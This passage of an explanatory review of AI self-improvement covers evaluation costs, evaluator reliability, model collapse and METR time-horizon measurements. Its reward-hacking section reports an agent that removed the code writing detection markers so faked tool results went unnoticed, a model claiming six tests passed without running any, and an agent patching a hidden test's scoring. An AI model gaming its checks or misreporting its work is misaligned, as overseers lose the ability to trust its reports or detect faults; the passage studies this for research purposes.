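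### The cost of testing every change

In AIDE², grading a rewrite cost far more than proposing it. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured this kind of overhead for several methods. Their unit is the token, a short chunk of text that a model reads or writes and that providers charge for. The "RSI tax" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) is the number of tokens that an agent spends on improving itself, including failed attempts:

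$$N_{\text{total}} = N_{\text{task}} + N_{\text{RSI}}$$

The agents worked through sequences of programming and command-line tasks, and each task counted towards the score before the agent could learn from it. Three of the methods search for better harness code or reusable skills and test candidates by repeating earlier tasks. In these three, testing accounted for 75% to 94% of the tax, which was always larger than the cost of the tasks themselves.

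Zhang, Li and Wang compared them with something much simpler. After every four tasks, the model revises one short set of notes about its failures, and nothing tests whether the new notes are better. This matched or beat the three search methods in all four combinations of model and tasks, with 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. The results for 89 command-line tasks with the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are typical:

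| Method | What it changes | Tasks solved | Tokens on tasks (millions) | Tokens on improvement (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Nothing | 69.7% | 186 | 0 |
| Short notes | One set of notes | 78.7% | 214 | 0.3 |
| Meta-Harness | Harness code | 77.5% | 184 | 578 |
| EvoSkill | Reusable skills | 71.9% | 182 | 716 |
| RRSI | Harness code, with curbs on benchmark-specific edits | 74.2% | 187 | 418 |

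The agent with notes beat Meta-Harness by one task out of 89, which means little. The difference in cost is too large to be chance, but how much it matters depends on how long the agent is used. Meta-Harness used 14% fewer tokens on the tasks themselves than the agent with notes. If it had stopped searching at the end and kept that saving, the savings would have covered the cost of its search after about 1,700 tasks in all. A company with thousands of similar jobs a day might reasonably pay for such a search. In the experiment, the agents could use what they had learned for at most 89 tasks, and for only 15 in the programming sequences.

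Another way to reduce the cost is to stop scoring candidates on tasks. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, built a system called ELITE that chooses among changes by reading the code. In each round, the current agent proposes seven improvements and writes each one into a separate copy of itself. Simple scripts check that the copies run and still have the parts an agent needs. The model then reads the copies that pass, identifies which changes complement, duplicate or contradict one another, and writes a compatible set into one new version. That version replaces the old one if it passes a stricter check, which includes trying out its tools and main routine.

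Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and its relative, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. All three started from the same agent and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each one's score is an average over three runs.

| | Starting agent | ELITE | Darwin | Huxley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, not used in the search | 64.0% | 73.3% | 63.3% | 65.3% |
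| Polyglot, not used in the search | 64.0% | 69.3% | 62.7% | 64.7% |
| Hours taken | | 4.9 | 43.2 | 15.7 |
| Approximate cost | | $8 | $45 | $30 |

The Darwin and Huxley machines had an advantage in the first row because the 60 tasks used for the final score had also guided their search. Their scores on the other two benchmarks barely changed, which suggests they had mostly learned to do well on those 60 tasks. The original Darwin experiments did find gains on other benchmarks, so whether gains carry over may depend on the model and the tasks.

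"Evaluation-free" is a slight exaggeration, because ELITE still uses the scripts and the model's own reading of the code as an evaluator. It relies heavily on the scripts. Without them, the score on the 60 tasks ended at 59.4%, about where it began, and the other two scores fell well below the starting agent's. The scripts also can't detect a version that runs properly but works less well. In a run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, two of the five accepted updates lowered the score. The first of the five raised it from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the other four together added only five points.

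The method also helped a stronger model with a well-established harness. With Claude Opus 5.5, the score on the same 60 tasks rose from 71.7% to 83.3% over six accepted updates.

### A loop in production

A bad update to an agent that deals with customers can harm the company as well as lower a benchmark score. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan, uses for its customer-service agent. The aim was to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a smaller in-house model. The loop retrains the model's weights, like the methods in the previous section, but it also has to deal with faults in the harness.

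The company's model handles part of the real traffic. A stronger outside model looks for failures in those conversations and works out what caused each one. If a tool or written procedure caused the failure, the staff responsible for it fix it. If the company's model caused it, the outside model finds the first wrong decision and prepares a correction. The company's model then learns from a copy of itself that is shown the diagnosis and correction. A new version must do at least as well as the old one in simulated conversations and perform comparably to GPT-5.4 with real customers. A person then approves the release.

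Over five rounds, the share of inspected conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. Customer satisfaction, a useful measure because it doesn't depend on another AI model's judgment, rose from 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it. Fully replacing GPT-5.4 lowered the running cost per order by 70.5%. The share of simulated cases that the model handled correctly rose only from 93.0% to 94.1% and stayed below GPT-5.4's.

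CARE is the most practical of these systems and one of the least autonomous. People repair the code that wraps the model, though an agent could rewrite that code by itself. The model also cannot change the inspection or the training method.

### Does the improved system make better improvements?

AIDE² raised its score seven times while its editor stayed the same. A series of gains therefore doesn't prove recursion, since a fixed editor can produce one given enough attempts. To find out whether a system has become better at making improvements, researchers have to compare its earlier and later editors.

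Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, describe how. The old and the new improver each receive the same starting system and the same budget, and the researchers measure how much better each one makes it. If $I$ is an improver, $A$ the starting system, $B$ the budget and $S$ the score on a fixed test, the gain is

$$\Delta(I) = S(I(A, B)) - S(A)$$

and the loop is recursive if $\Delta(I_{\text{new}}) > \Delta(I_{\text{old}})$. The starting system must be the same because a weak system is usually easier to improve than a strong one. The budget must be the same because an improver that tries more changes will find more good ones.

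An agent's score on ordinary tasks doesn't reliably show how well it can improve itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding is also better at editing itself. This is plausible, since editing itself is a coding task, but Liu and colleagues point out that the Huxley-Gödel Machine experiments found cases where high-scoring agents produced disappointing descendants.

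Zhang, Hu and colleagues had already run a looser version of the test in 2025. In a control experiment, the original agent made every edit, even as the agents it edited improved. The gains soon tapered off, while agents that edited themselves kept improving. This is evidence of recursion, because the two experiments differed only in which agent did the editing. The test was less direct, though, because the two editors were soon working on different agents.

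In *Hyperagents*, a 2026 system, agents can also rewrite the procedure that produces new agents. Its developers measure how well an improver works directly, using a metric called improvement@k. They freeze the improver and let it produce $k$ candidates from a common starting agent. They then choose the best candidate on one set of tasks and measure its gain on another. The metric fixes the number of candidates but not the computing power spent on each, so an improver that uses more can still have an edge.

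MetaRSI-v1 has produced the clearest positive result. It updates its data, harness and model, and can also update the rules it uses to make those changes. From the same starting point, it gained 7.2 points in the second round with the updated rules and 4.9 with the original ones. After five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7 points. The budgets exclude the resources used to update the rules, which Liu and colleagues count separately, so the net advantage is smaller than these figures suggest. MetaRSI-v1 became better at improving itself, but each round still yielded less than the last under both sets of rules.

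Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an "ignition test" on AIDE². They used AIDE47, the version from step 47, as the outer agent and compared it with Weco's production agent in the same role. Both worked to improve AIDE47's code, in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 for AIDE47 and 0.782 for the production agent. AIDE47 came close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, but the runs varied so much that the researchers consider the result inconclusive.

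The comparison was also demanding, because it set AIDE47 against the strong production agent that had written it. The researchers did not give the same job to AIDE47's ancestor, the pared-down agent from the start of the run, so AIDE47 may be a much better improver than that ancestor and still only tie with the production agent. Both sides also finished close to 0.778, the grade at which the original eight-day run had ended, so the tasks may have left a better improver little room to stand out. A firmer answer would take more runs on each side and a full set of outside tests for every final agent, which Srikanth and colleagues call prohibitively expensive.

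## How does the system know that a change is an improvement?

AIDE²'s ignition test was inconclusive because its scores were too noisy to tell the two improvers apart. Every self-improving system faces some version of this problem. Such a system keeps whatever its evaluator rates as better, so it misses improvements that the evaluator can't detect and accepts useless or harmful changes that the evaluator rates too highly.

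These errors don't cancel out, because the loop selects for them. The score of a change is

$$S = V + e$$

where $V$ is its true value and $e$ is the evaluator's error. Suppose that 100 edits are all worthless ($V = 0$) and that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the highest-scoring edit will then look about 2.5 points better than the original. With 1,000 edits, it will look about 3.2 points better. Retesting the winner on fresh tasks exposes this kind of luck. It doesn't expose a consistent error, such as a judge's preference for long answers, and a loop that runs for many rounds tends to exploit consistent errors.

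### Four kinds of evaluator

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from most to least reliable.

| Evaluator | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Lean checks a proof | Whether the theorem is the one people wanted |
| Execution feedback | A program runs against a set of tests | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Learned judge | A language model marks an essay | Whatever the judge misunderstands or is biased about |
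| The model's own confidence | The model's most common answer counts as correct | Any mistake that the model makes consistently |

The less reliable evaluators cover more tasks. A language model can give an opinion on anything, including a letter of condolence, which a proof checker can't assess. Learned judges are popular because they cover so much and often agree with people. An influential early study that Chen and colleagues cite found agreement about 80% of the time, but also found that judges favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers they wrote themselves. Another study in the survey trained models against a reward model and found that as the score rose, real quality improved at first and then fell.

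Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the loops with the most convincing improvements tend to use the more reliable evaluators, though they call this a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". For example, AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch, which found new mathematical constructions, both score programs by running them.

Evaluators may not explain why some fields have more successes, because the tasks differ too. Mathematics and code may suit self-improvement for other reasons, such as having a lot of good training material. Researchers also prefer fields where results are easy to check and experiments are fast and easy to publish, so these fields would have more successes even if evaluators made no difference. Repairing R-Zero's invalid questions provides better evidence that evaluators matter, because it improved the training signal for a given model and the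 model's maths scores rose.

ELITE is a partial exception to this pattern, since it chose edits by reading code and still did better on new benchmarks than the Darwin and Huxley machines, which ran tests. A test that is reliable when used once can become a poor guide after a system has used it to select hundreds of changes.

A good evaluator is also not enough. Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which a model trained on coding problems with a trustworthy pass-or-fail reward. Within the same run, the share of problems it solved at the first attempt rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. Standard methods for limiting how far a model drifts did not prevent the collapse. Since the reward was sound, the fault lay in the training process.

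### Models that check their own reasoning

In the simplest loop, a model is prompted to review its answer and correct any mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) tested this without outside feedback, and the models of the time scored lower on every benchmark after self-correction, according to a summary in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024). The 2024 paper also cites a likely cause, that models could not reliably find mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases.

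A model that can't find its mistakes will change some correct answers as well as wrong ones. If $a$ is the share of answers that are correct at first, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the review fixes and $s$ the share of correct answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

$$(1 - a)f - as$$

If a model with 70% accuracy reviews its answers, fixing 10% of the wrong ones and spoiling 10% of the correct ones, its accuracy falls to 66%. To benefit from the review, it must fix wrong answers at more than 2.3 times the rate at which it spoils correct ones. At 90% accuracy, it must fix them at more than nine times that rate, so a more accurate model needs a review that is much better at telling wrong answers from correct ones.

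Finding the mistake is only part of the difficulty. The introspection paper by Zhang and colleagues cites experiments in which models often failed to correct an error even after someone pointed it out. It also describes cases where flawed reflection strengthened a false belief.

Repeating the review doesn't help much either. In the Mirror Loop study, which Chen and colleagues summarise, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The new information in each revision fell by 55%, so the models were increasingly rewording what they already had. After a single outside check in the third round, their revisions began adding more new information again.

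Later research has narrowed the original finding. Unaided review has some value when the task has explicit requirements the model can check, such as a word limit, and less value for open-ended reasoning. Developers can also train models to revise better. ThinkTwice alternates between training a model to solve problems and training it to refine its solutions, and rewards both according to whether the final answer is correct. A model trained this way may revise well without outside help, although its training relied on an outside signal of correctness.

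### Judges that confirm their own mistakes

Training on a model's own judgments can make its errors permanent. Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, giving the same wrong answer eight times and the right one twice. If the most common answer counts as correct, training rewards the mistake and makes it more likely. If the model had instead been right eight times and wrong twice, the same rule would have removed the remaining errors.

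So this kind of training mostly makes a model more certain of the answers it already tends to give. Its score can rise at first, because its most common answer to many questions is right. The gains stop once the model answers consistently, and by then its remaining mistakes are consistent too. In a study reported by Chen and colleagues, Tan and co-workers found that when models rewarded themselves according to their confidence, the rewards systematically favoured the models' most confident mistakes.

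The same mechanism can also affect models that work with images. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model rewarded for consistent answers learned to give them while paying too little attention to the image. A model can easily be consistent by guessing from the wording of the question.

Adding another layer of judging doesn't automatically solve the problem. Meta-Rewarding, the 2024 method that levelled off in its fourth round, also had the model judge its own judgments. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese history of self-improving AI, says that this second layer of judging gradually drifted towards giving high scores. If one model fills all the roles, each layer is likely to have the same blind spots. Some newer systems have separate groups of models assess one another, which helps to the extent that the groups make different mistakes.

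### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, in which a system exploits its evaluator, is older than language models. The Huxiu history includes a case from EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in 1981 to invent and revise its own rules of thumb. EURISKO rated each rule by the discoveries it had contributed to. One rule rose almost to the top rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something.

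In an appendix to *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe a modern equivalent from a run of the system intended to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its prompt grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a made-up command and results instead of using a tool. In one transcript, it reported that six tests had passed, although it had not run any.

To detect when a model was imitating a tool instead of using it, the researchers' software added special markers to the record of each real tool use. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the tool use was fake. An agent could score up to two points for avoiding such imitations and actually using its tools. Over 150 rounds, one line of agents reached 1.67 through legitimate changes, such as deleting imaginary results from the output. Another reached 2.0 after only two edits by removing the code that wrote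 the markers, so the model could still invent results without being detected.

The agents had instructions not to change the markers, and the researchers had hidden the checking code from them. Hiding the code helped, since reward hacking was more frequent when agents could read it, but it was not enough because the checker relied on records that the agents produced. An evaluator is secure only if the system can't alter the evaluator's code or the evidence it uses.

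AIDE² separates the agent from the evaluator more strictly by grading agents on hidden data. Srikanth and colleagues report that about a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had beaten the current best agent on the scores that agents can see. A loop that relied on the visible scores would have accepted them.

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking directly, on a type of task that was not used in the selection. The agents had to speed up *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics chips, and could see only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then used the kernels in training real models. They counted it as reward hacking if a kernel sped up by more than 2% on its own but lost over half of that gain or crashed during training. Across 38 combinations of kernel and model, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% for AIDE47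 and 32% for the final agent. The rate for Weco's production agent was 39%.

This result is encouraging because selection on hidden data apparently favoured agents whose improvements were real. But the definition of hacking also includes kernels that failed for other reasons, so part of the decline may reflect better engineering rather than less hacking. The researchers could not tell which rewrites caused the decline, and almost a third of cases still counted as hacking at the end.

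The final agent also fixed a bug in one of the hidden tests. The test's scoring script threw out every case if one failed, and the agent added a patch so that the others still counted. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop repaired the broken test rather than exploiting it. The repair also helped the agent's score, since a crashed test earns no credit. If a patch in the agent's code could change how a hidden test ran, the agent was not fully separated from its evaluator.

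A system can sometimes detect that its score has become misleading. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, which ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights over several weeks, with no human in the loop. New versions kept setting records on its internal score without doing better on an external target. The system could identify the mismatch because it had a second, independent score to compare with the first, and it began to treat such records as evidence against a version.

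### Training on earlier models' output

Model collapse can occur even when nothing exploits a score. Each generation of a model learns from text the previous generation wrote, and rare material disappears by chance. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain bird, and each generation trains on a thousand documents written by the previous one. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model never learns about the bird, so later models can't learn about it either.

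Shumailov and co-workers showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose these rare cases and degenerate. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a simple model of the loss. If $q_i$ is the share of outputs of type $i$, one measure of diversity is

$$D = 1 - \sum_i q_i^2$$

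This is the chance that two random outputs are of different types. If each generation copies the proportions in a random sample of $N$ outputs from the last, then on average

$$D_{\text{next}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right) D$$

Diversity therefore shrinks every generation, but slowly when the sample is large. With 1,000 outputs, diversity would halve in about 700 generations, although many rare types would disappear much sooner. Imperfect training can add distortions that this calculation leaves out.

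The outcome depends heavily on what happens to the original data, and it is worst when new output replaces all of it. Zenil and colleagues cite later studies that prevented the decline by adding new output to the old data, and others that kept errors under control by mixing in real data or correcting the output. Zhang and colleagues cite a more pessimistic result, in which even a tiny share of synthetic data stopped larger training sets from producing further gains. These results don't contradict one another, because the studies use different procedures and ask different questions, and a model can stop benefiting from more data without getting worse every generation.

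Many self-improvement loops, like STaR, filter their output before reusing it, but filtering can still reduce variety. Chen and colleagues report that in loops where a model sets its own problems, the proposer tends to settle on the narrow range of problems that earn a reward, which leaves the solver with little new to learn.

### Does a closed loop have to degenerate?

Zenil and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that recursive training alone will not lead to an intelligence explosion. They begin with a model that produces outputs with distribution $Q$ and a successor, with distribution $R$, that trains only to imitate it. The successor's average loss, which training tries to minimise, is

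$$H(Q) + D_{\text{KL}}(Q \| R)$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the old model's output is, and the successor can't change it. The second measures how far the successor differs from the old model, and it reaches its minimum, zero, when the two are identical. The best possible result is therefore an exact copy. In practice, samples are finite and training is imperfect, so the successor will differ somewhat, but nothing steers those differences toward improvement. To improve, the loop needs some criterion besides resemblance to its own output.

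An earlier version of the argument went further. As Chen and colleagues report it, a system must degenerate if the share of outside information in its training shrinks towards zero. Zenil and colleagues now reject this as too strong. In their model, each generation mixes a share $\alpha_t$ of real data with the old model's output, and the share of the original error that remains after $t$ generations is

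$$\beta_t = (1 - \alpha_0)(1 - \alpha_1) \cdots (1 - \alpha_{t-1})$$

The total amount of correction over time matters more than the share of real data in any one generation. If the shares in successive generations are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 generations, and it keeps falling towards zero even though the shares do too. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they shrink too quickly, and half of the error remains forever.

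The argument about imitation is sound, but it applies only to loops that imitate. The rules of the game, for example, gave AlphaZero's loop an independent standard. Zenil and colleagues accept such cases and say these loops aren't closed in the relevant sense. They define a loop as closed to the extent that its training targets, evidence and evaluators all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness.

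This makes the claim easier to defend but much weaker. If any loop with an independent standard counts as open, the argument doesn't show that self-improvement needs people. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge this and distinguish a system that needs little human labour from one that has lost contact with outside evidence. A loop that needs no human labour can still be corrected by a proof checker, a laboratory instrument or the behaviour of real users.

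*Infinity Machine* (2026) gives a small example. In October 2026, its developers told a research agent to choose an open problem whose best known result a program could check exactly, and to improve on that result without their intervention. The agent chose a problem that involved finding the largest set of code words that are sufficiently different from one another. It found a set of 223, wrote a separate checker from the problem statement and confirmed that the set was valid. The public record was also 223, so the agent reported "No improvement". The exact check and the published record kept it from claiming a false success. The run took an hour and 42 minutes and cost $9.86.

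Another objection, from information theory, is that processing can't extract more information about the world than a system's data and background knowledge contain. Without new observations, for example, a system can't establish the side effects of a new drug if nothing in its data bears on them. But much of the information a system already has is hard to use without further computation. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, yet AlphaZero needed millions of games to learn which moves were good. A closed-loop system may therefore improve a great deal in mathematics or programming with few new observations, while one that studies medicine will need experiments.

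No one yet knows how much outside correction a loop needs. Chen and colleagues call this the "exchange rate of grounding" and list it first among the field's open problems. The simple mixing model doesn't answer this question, because a proof checker or a failed experiment doesn't correspond to any particular share of the training data.

### When nobody has a good score

Grounding becomes harder when the evaluator also has to improve. A chess program can use the same rules forever, but a system that does open-ended research must decide which questions to ask and what would count as an answer. Chen and colleagues divide this work into two parts. The first is judging whether a proposed project is sound, which researchers can test by comparing a model's opinions with experts' opinions. The second is coming up with projects and noticing when one is no longer worth pursuing, and there is no comparable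 test for this.

A loop can therefore have a reliable evaluator, varied data and stable training, and still spend years on the wrong question. Chen and colleagues call this *frame lock-in*. The other failures show up in quantities the loop can measure, such as falling diversity or a gap between two scores, but frame lock-in doesn't, because the loop is succeeding by its own standard. A-Evolve-Training could detect that its internal metric had stopped tracking the external target, but it had no way to check whether that target was worth pursuing. Even the ideal machine in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* has this limitation, since it evaluates any new goal by its old one.

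There is little direct evidence of frame lock-in. In one study cited in the survey, records of earlier failed attempts sped up agents' work but could also keep a capable agent from trying approaches that earlier runs had not explored. The survey also cites a paper warning that AI scientists may pursue what is easy to measure rather than what is important. Human researchers do this too, but they can argue about their goals with colleagues who have different ones.

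Researchers have suggested some partial substitutes for a score. In a 2026 paper that the survey discusses, Herrmann and Schmidhuber define an interesting task as one likely to lead to further progress in compression, which means finding patterns that allow a shorter description of the data. The definition is precise, but a system would have to estimate that progress before doing the work. Chen and colleagues propose giving systems deliberately outdated or badly chosen objectives and scoring them on whether they notice. One measure would be whether a system abandons a line of work while its score is still rising and later results show that it was right to. They considered such a benchmark feasible in July 2026, but nobody had built one.

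## Which capabilities would a system need to run the loop alone?

People do many jobs between one AI model and the next, such as abandoning questions that are no longer worth pursuing. A system that ran the loop alone would have to do all of these jobs or work without them.

### The six phases of AI research

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations, which is too general to describe work at an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) applies Epoch's categories to the company's own work and names them decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

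Suppose that a company wants its next model to make fewer mistakes in long calculations. The work might go like this:

| Phase | What happens | What a system would need to do it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | A manager judges that the problem is worth two weeks and a share of the company's chips | Research judgment, memory of earlier projects, access to computing power |
| Design | The team plans to train small models on two sets of worked calculations and compare them | Experiment design |
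| Build | Engineers write the training code and assemble the data | Long autonomous work |
| Run | A training run crashes overnight, and somebody finds the cause and restarts it | Error recovery, coordination of many agents |
| Analyse | One small model scores a point higher, and the team works out whether that was luck | Research judgment |
| Communicate | A report persuades the people planning the full-sized model to use the better data | Coordination, a record that later projects can use |

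*Research judgment*, often called research taste, is the ability to choose which problems and experiments are worth doing and which results to trust.

Epoch also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). At 4, the AI does most of the task while a person supervises and approves the result. A fully closed loop would need a 5 on every task it couldn't skip. It could probably skip some, such as writing memos, since AI systems may have better ways to inform one another. The ratings are Epoch's estimates, and Epoch acknowledges that future systems might make progress by methods that look nothing like human research. A list of human tasks would not include those methods, but any method that involves long series of experiments would still need most of the capabilities in the last column.

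### How small errors add up

Research takes many steps, and later steps rely on earlier ones. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the result, its chance of completing 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If the system also notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand goes wrong for good, and its chance rises to

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$$

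More generally, if $q$ is the chance of an error at each step, $c$ the share of errors that the system catches and $n$ the number of steps, the chance of success is

$$P = \left(1 - q(1 - c)\right)^n$$

Catching nine errors in ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many. Longer projects require a system to be better at both avoiding and catching errors. If a system makes an error in 1% of steps and catches nine in ten of them, it has a 37% chance of finishing 1,000 steps without an uncaught error. It would have to catch 99 in 100 to raise that chance to 90%.

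Some errors are much easier to catch than others. A crash produces an error message, but a program that accidentally trains a model on the test questions runs smoothly and produces an excellent score. A system that checks for errors only when scores are bad will miss this mistake.

The formula also treats errors as independent, which they often aren't. A system that has misunderstood the problem will make related mistakes at many steps, and it may repeat the misunderstanding when it checks its work. But many real errors do no harm. The calculation is useful mainly for showing how quickly a small error rate becomes a serious problem in a long project.

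### The length of task a model can finish

The best-known measure of long autonomous work is the *time horizon*, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need to do the task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and it averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve to the results that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The curve has the form

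$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With $\beta = 1$, for example, a model with a four-hour horizon would have an 80% chance on one-hour tasks and a 20% chance on 16-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do by how long they would take a person. Agents typically finish them several times faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude Mythos Preview as able to "work for" at least 16 hours, but that figure is the time a person would need.

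| Model | Year | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2025 | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About one working week |

The figure for Mythos Preview is a minimum because the model had reached the test's ceiling. METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes those 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. With so few long tasks, the results for strong models are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over twelve.

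In November 2026, METR extended its measurements to far longer tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The figure of about a week for GPT-6 Astra comes from this update, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. METR again had to rely on estimates of how long the new tasks would take people.

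METR's time horizons depend heavily on estimates of how long tasks take humans. In late November, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's earlier analysis, treating those times as uncertain instead of exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* found that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anything from about 5 to 28 hours. METR also averages only successful human attempts, and taking the failed ones into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

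Equal multiples on this scale also differ in how hard they are to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks get hardly any more difficult for AI between about two and 30 minutes of human time, then get steadily harder. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

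METR's choice of tasks is a bigger limitation for judging a closed loop. Its standard tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people whose completion times set the task lengths were also new to each problem, so a 40-hour task is closer to a week's work for a freelancer than for someone who knows the project. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. They also succeed much less often when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

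There is dispute over how far the results overstate performance at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons at 80% reliability with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the METR-style figures are inferred from models' scores on other benchmarks and the companies measured a different mix of work. A direct test also suggests that the results overstate performance. Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its index of general capability, real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

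### Reliability and error recovery

A 50% chance of success is too low for a system that works unattended. If a model had the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon would be about 1/69 of its 50% horizon. A model with a 16-hour 50% horizon would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. So there is no good measurement of how long a task models can complete at the reliability a long unattended project would need.

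Real failures also cluster on particular tasks. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks about as long as its time horizon, a little over two hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts and a perfect checker would have solved 97% of the tasks. Because the failures clustered, retrying could solve at most about two thirds.

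Newer models show a similar gap between occasional and reliable success. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports on 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, still thinks the measured time horizon understated what such models could do. Agents had also written imperfect versions of a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

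Few tests measure error recovery by itself. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its researchers' work, where people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The figure is imprecise, because an AI classifier judged the sessions and a researcher may step in for reasons other than an error, such as a change of plan. But it shows that success rates can depend on a good deal of human help, which a fully closed loop would have to replace.

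### Building and running experiments

Models are strongest in the build and run phases. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code on its data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had *saturated* the benchmark 15 months later, meaning they scored close to the maximum. Saturated scores are often a little below 100% because some questions contain errors.

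Rerunning somebody else's experiment takes a lot of practical skill, such as installing old software and working out which script produced which chart. But the original researchers have already chosen the question, designed the study and written most of the code. A benchmark also can't be used to compare models that already score near the maximum on it.

Anthropic tests how well Claude works as an agent that writes and improves code. Each new Claude model gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

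Anthropic warns against expecting a 52-fold speedup in real training. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting program is, and engineers have already spent years improving a company's main training code. Comparisons between models on the same program are more informative. The comparison with people is less complete because it gives the time a researcher needs to reach a fourfold speedup, not how far the researcher would get in a month.

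Speeding up a program also differs from speeding up research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial in which people had eight working hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 assigned to each person at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The design is useful because it measures the time people save on a fixed task, but it doesn't show what either model could do alone.

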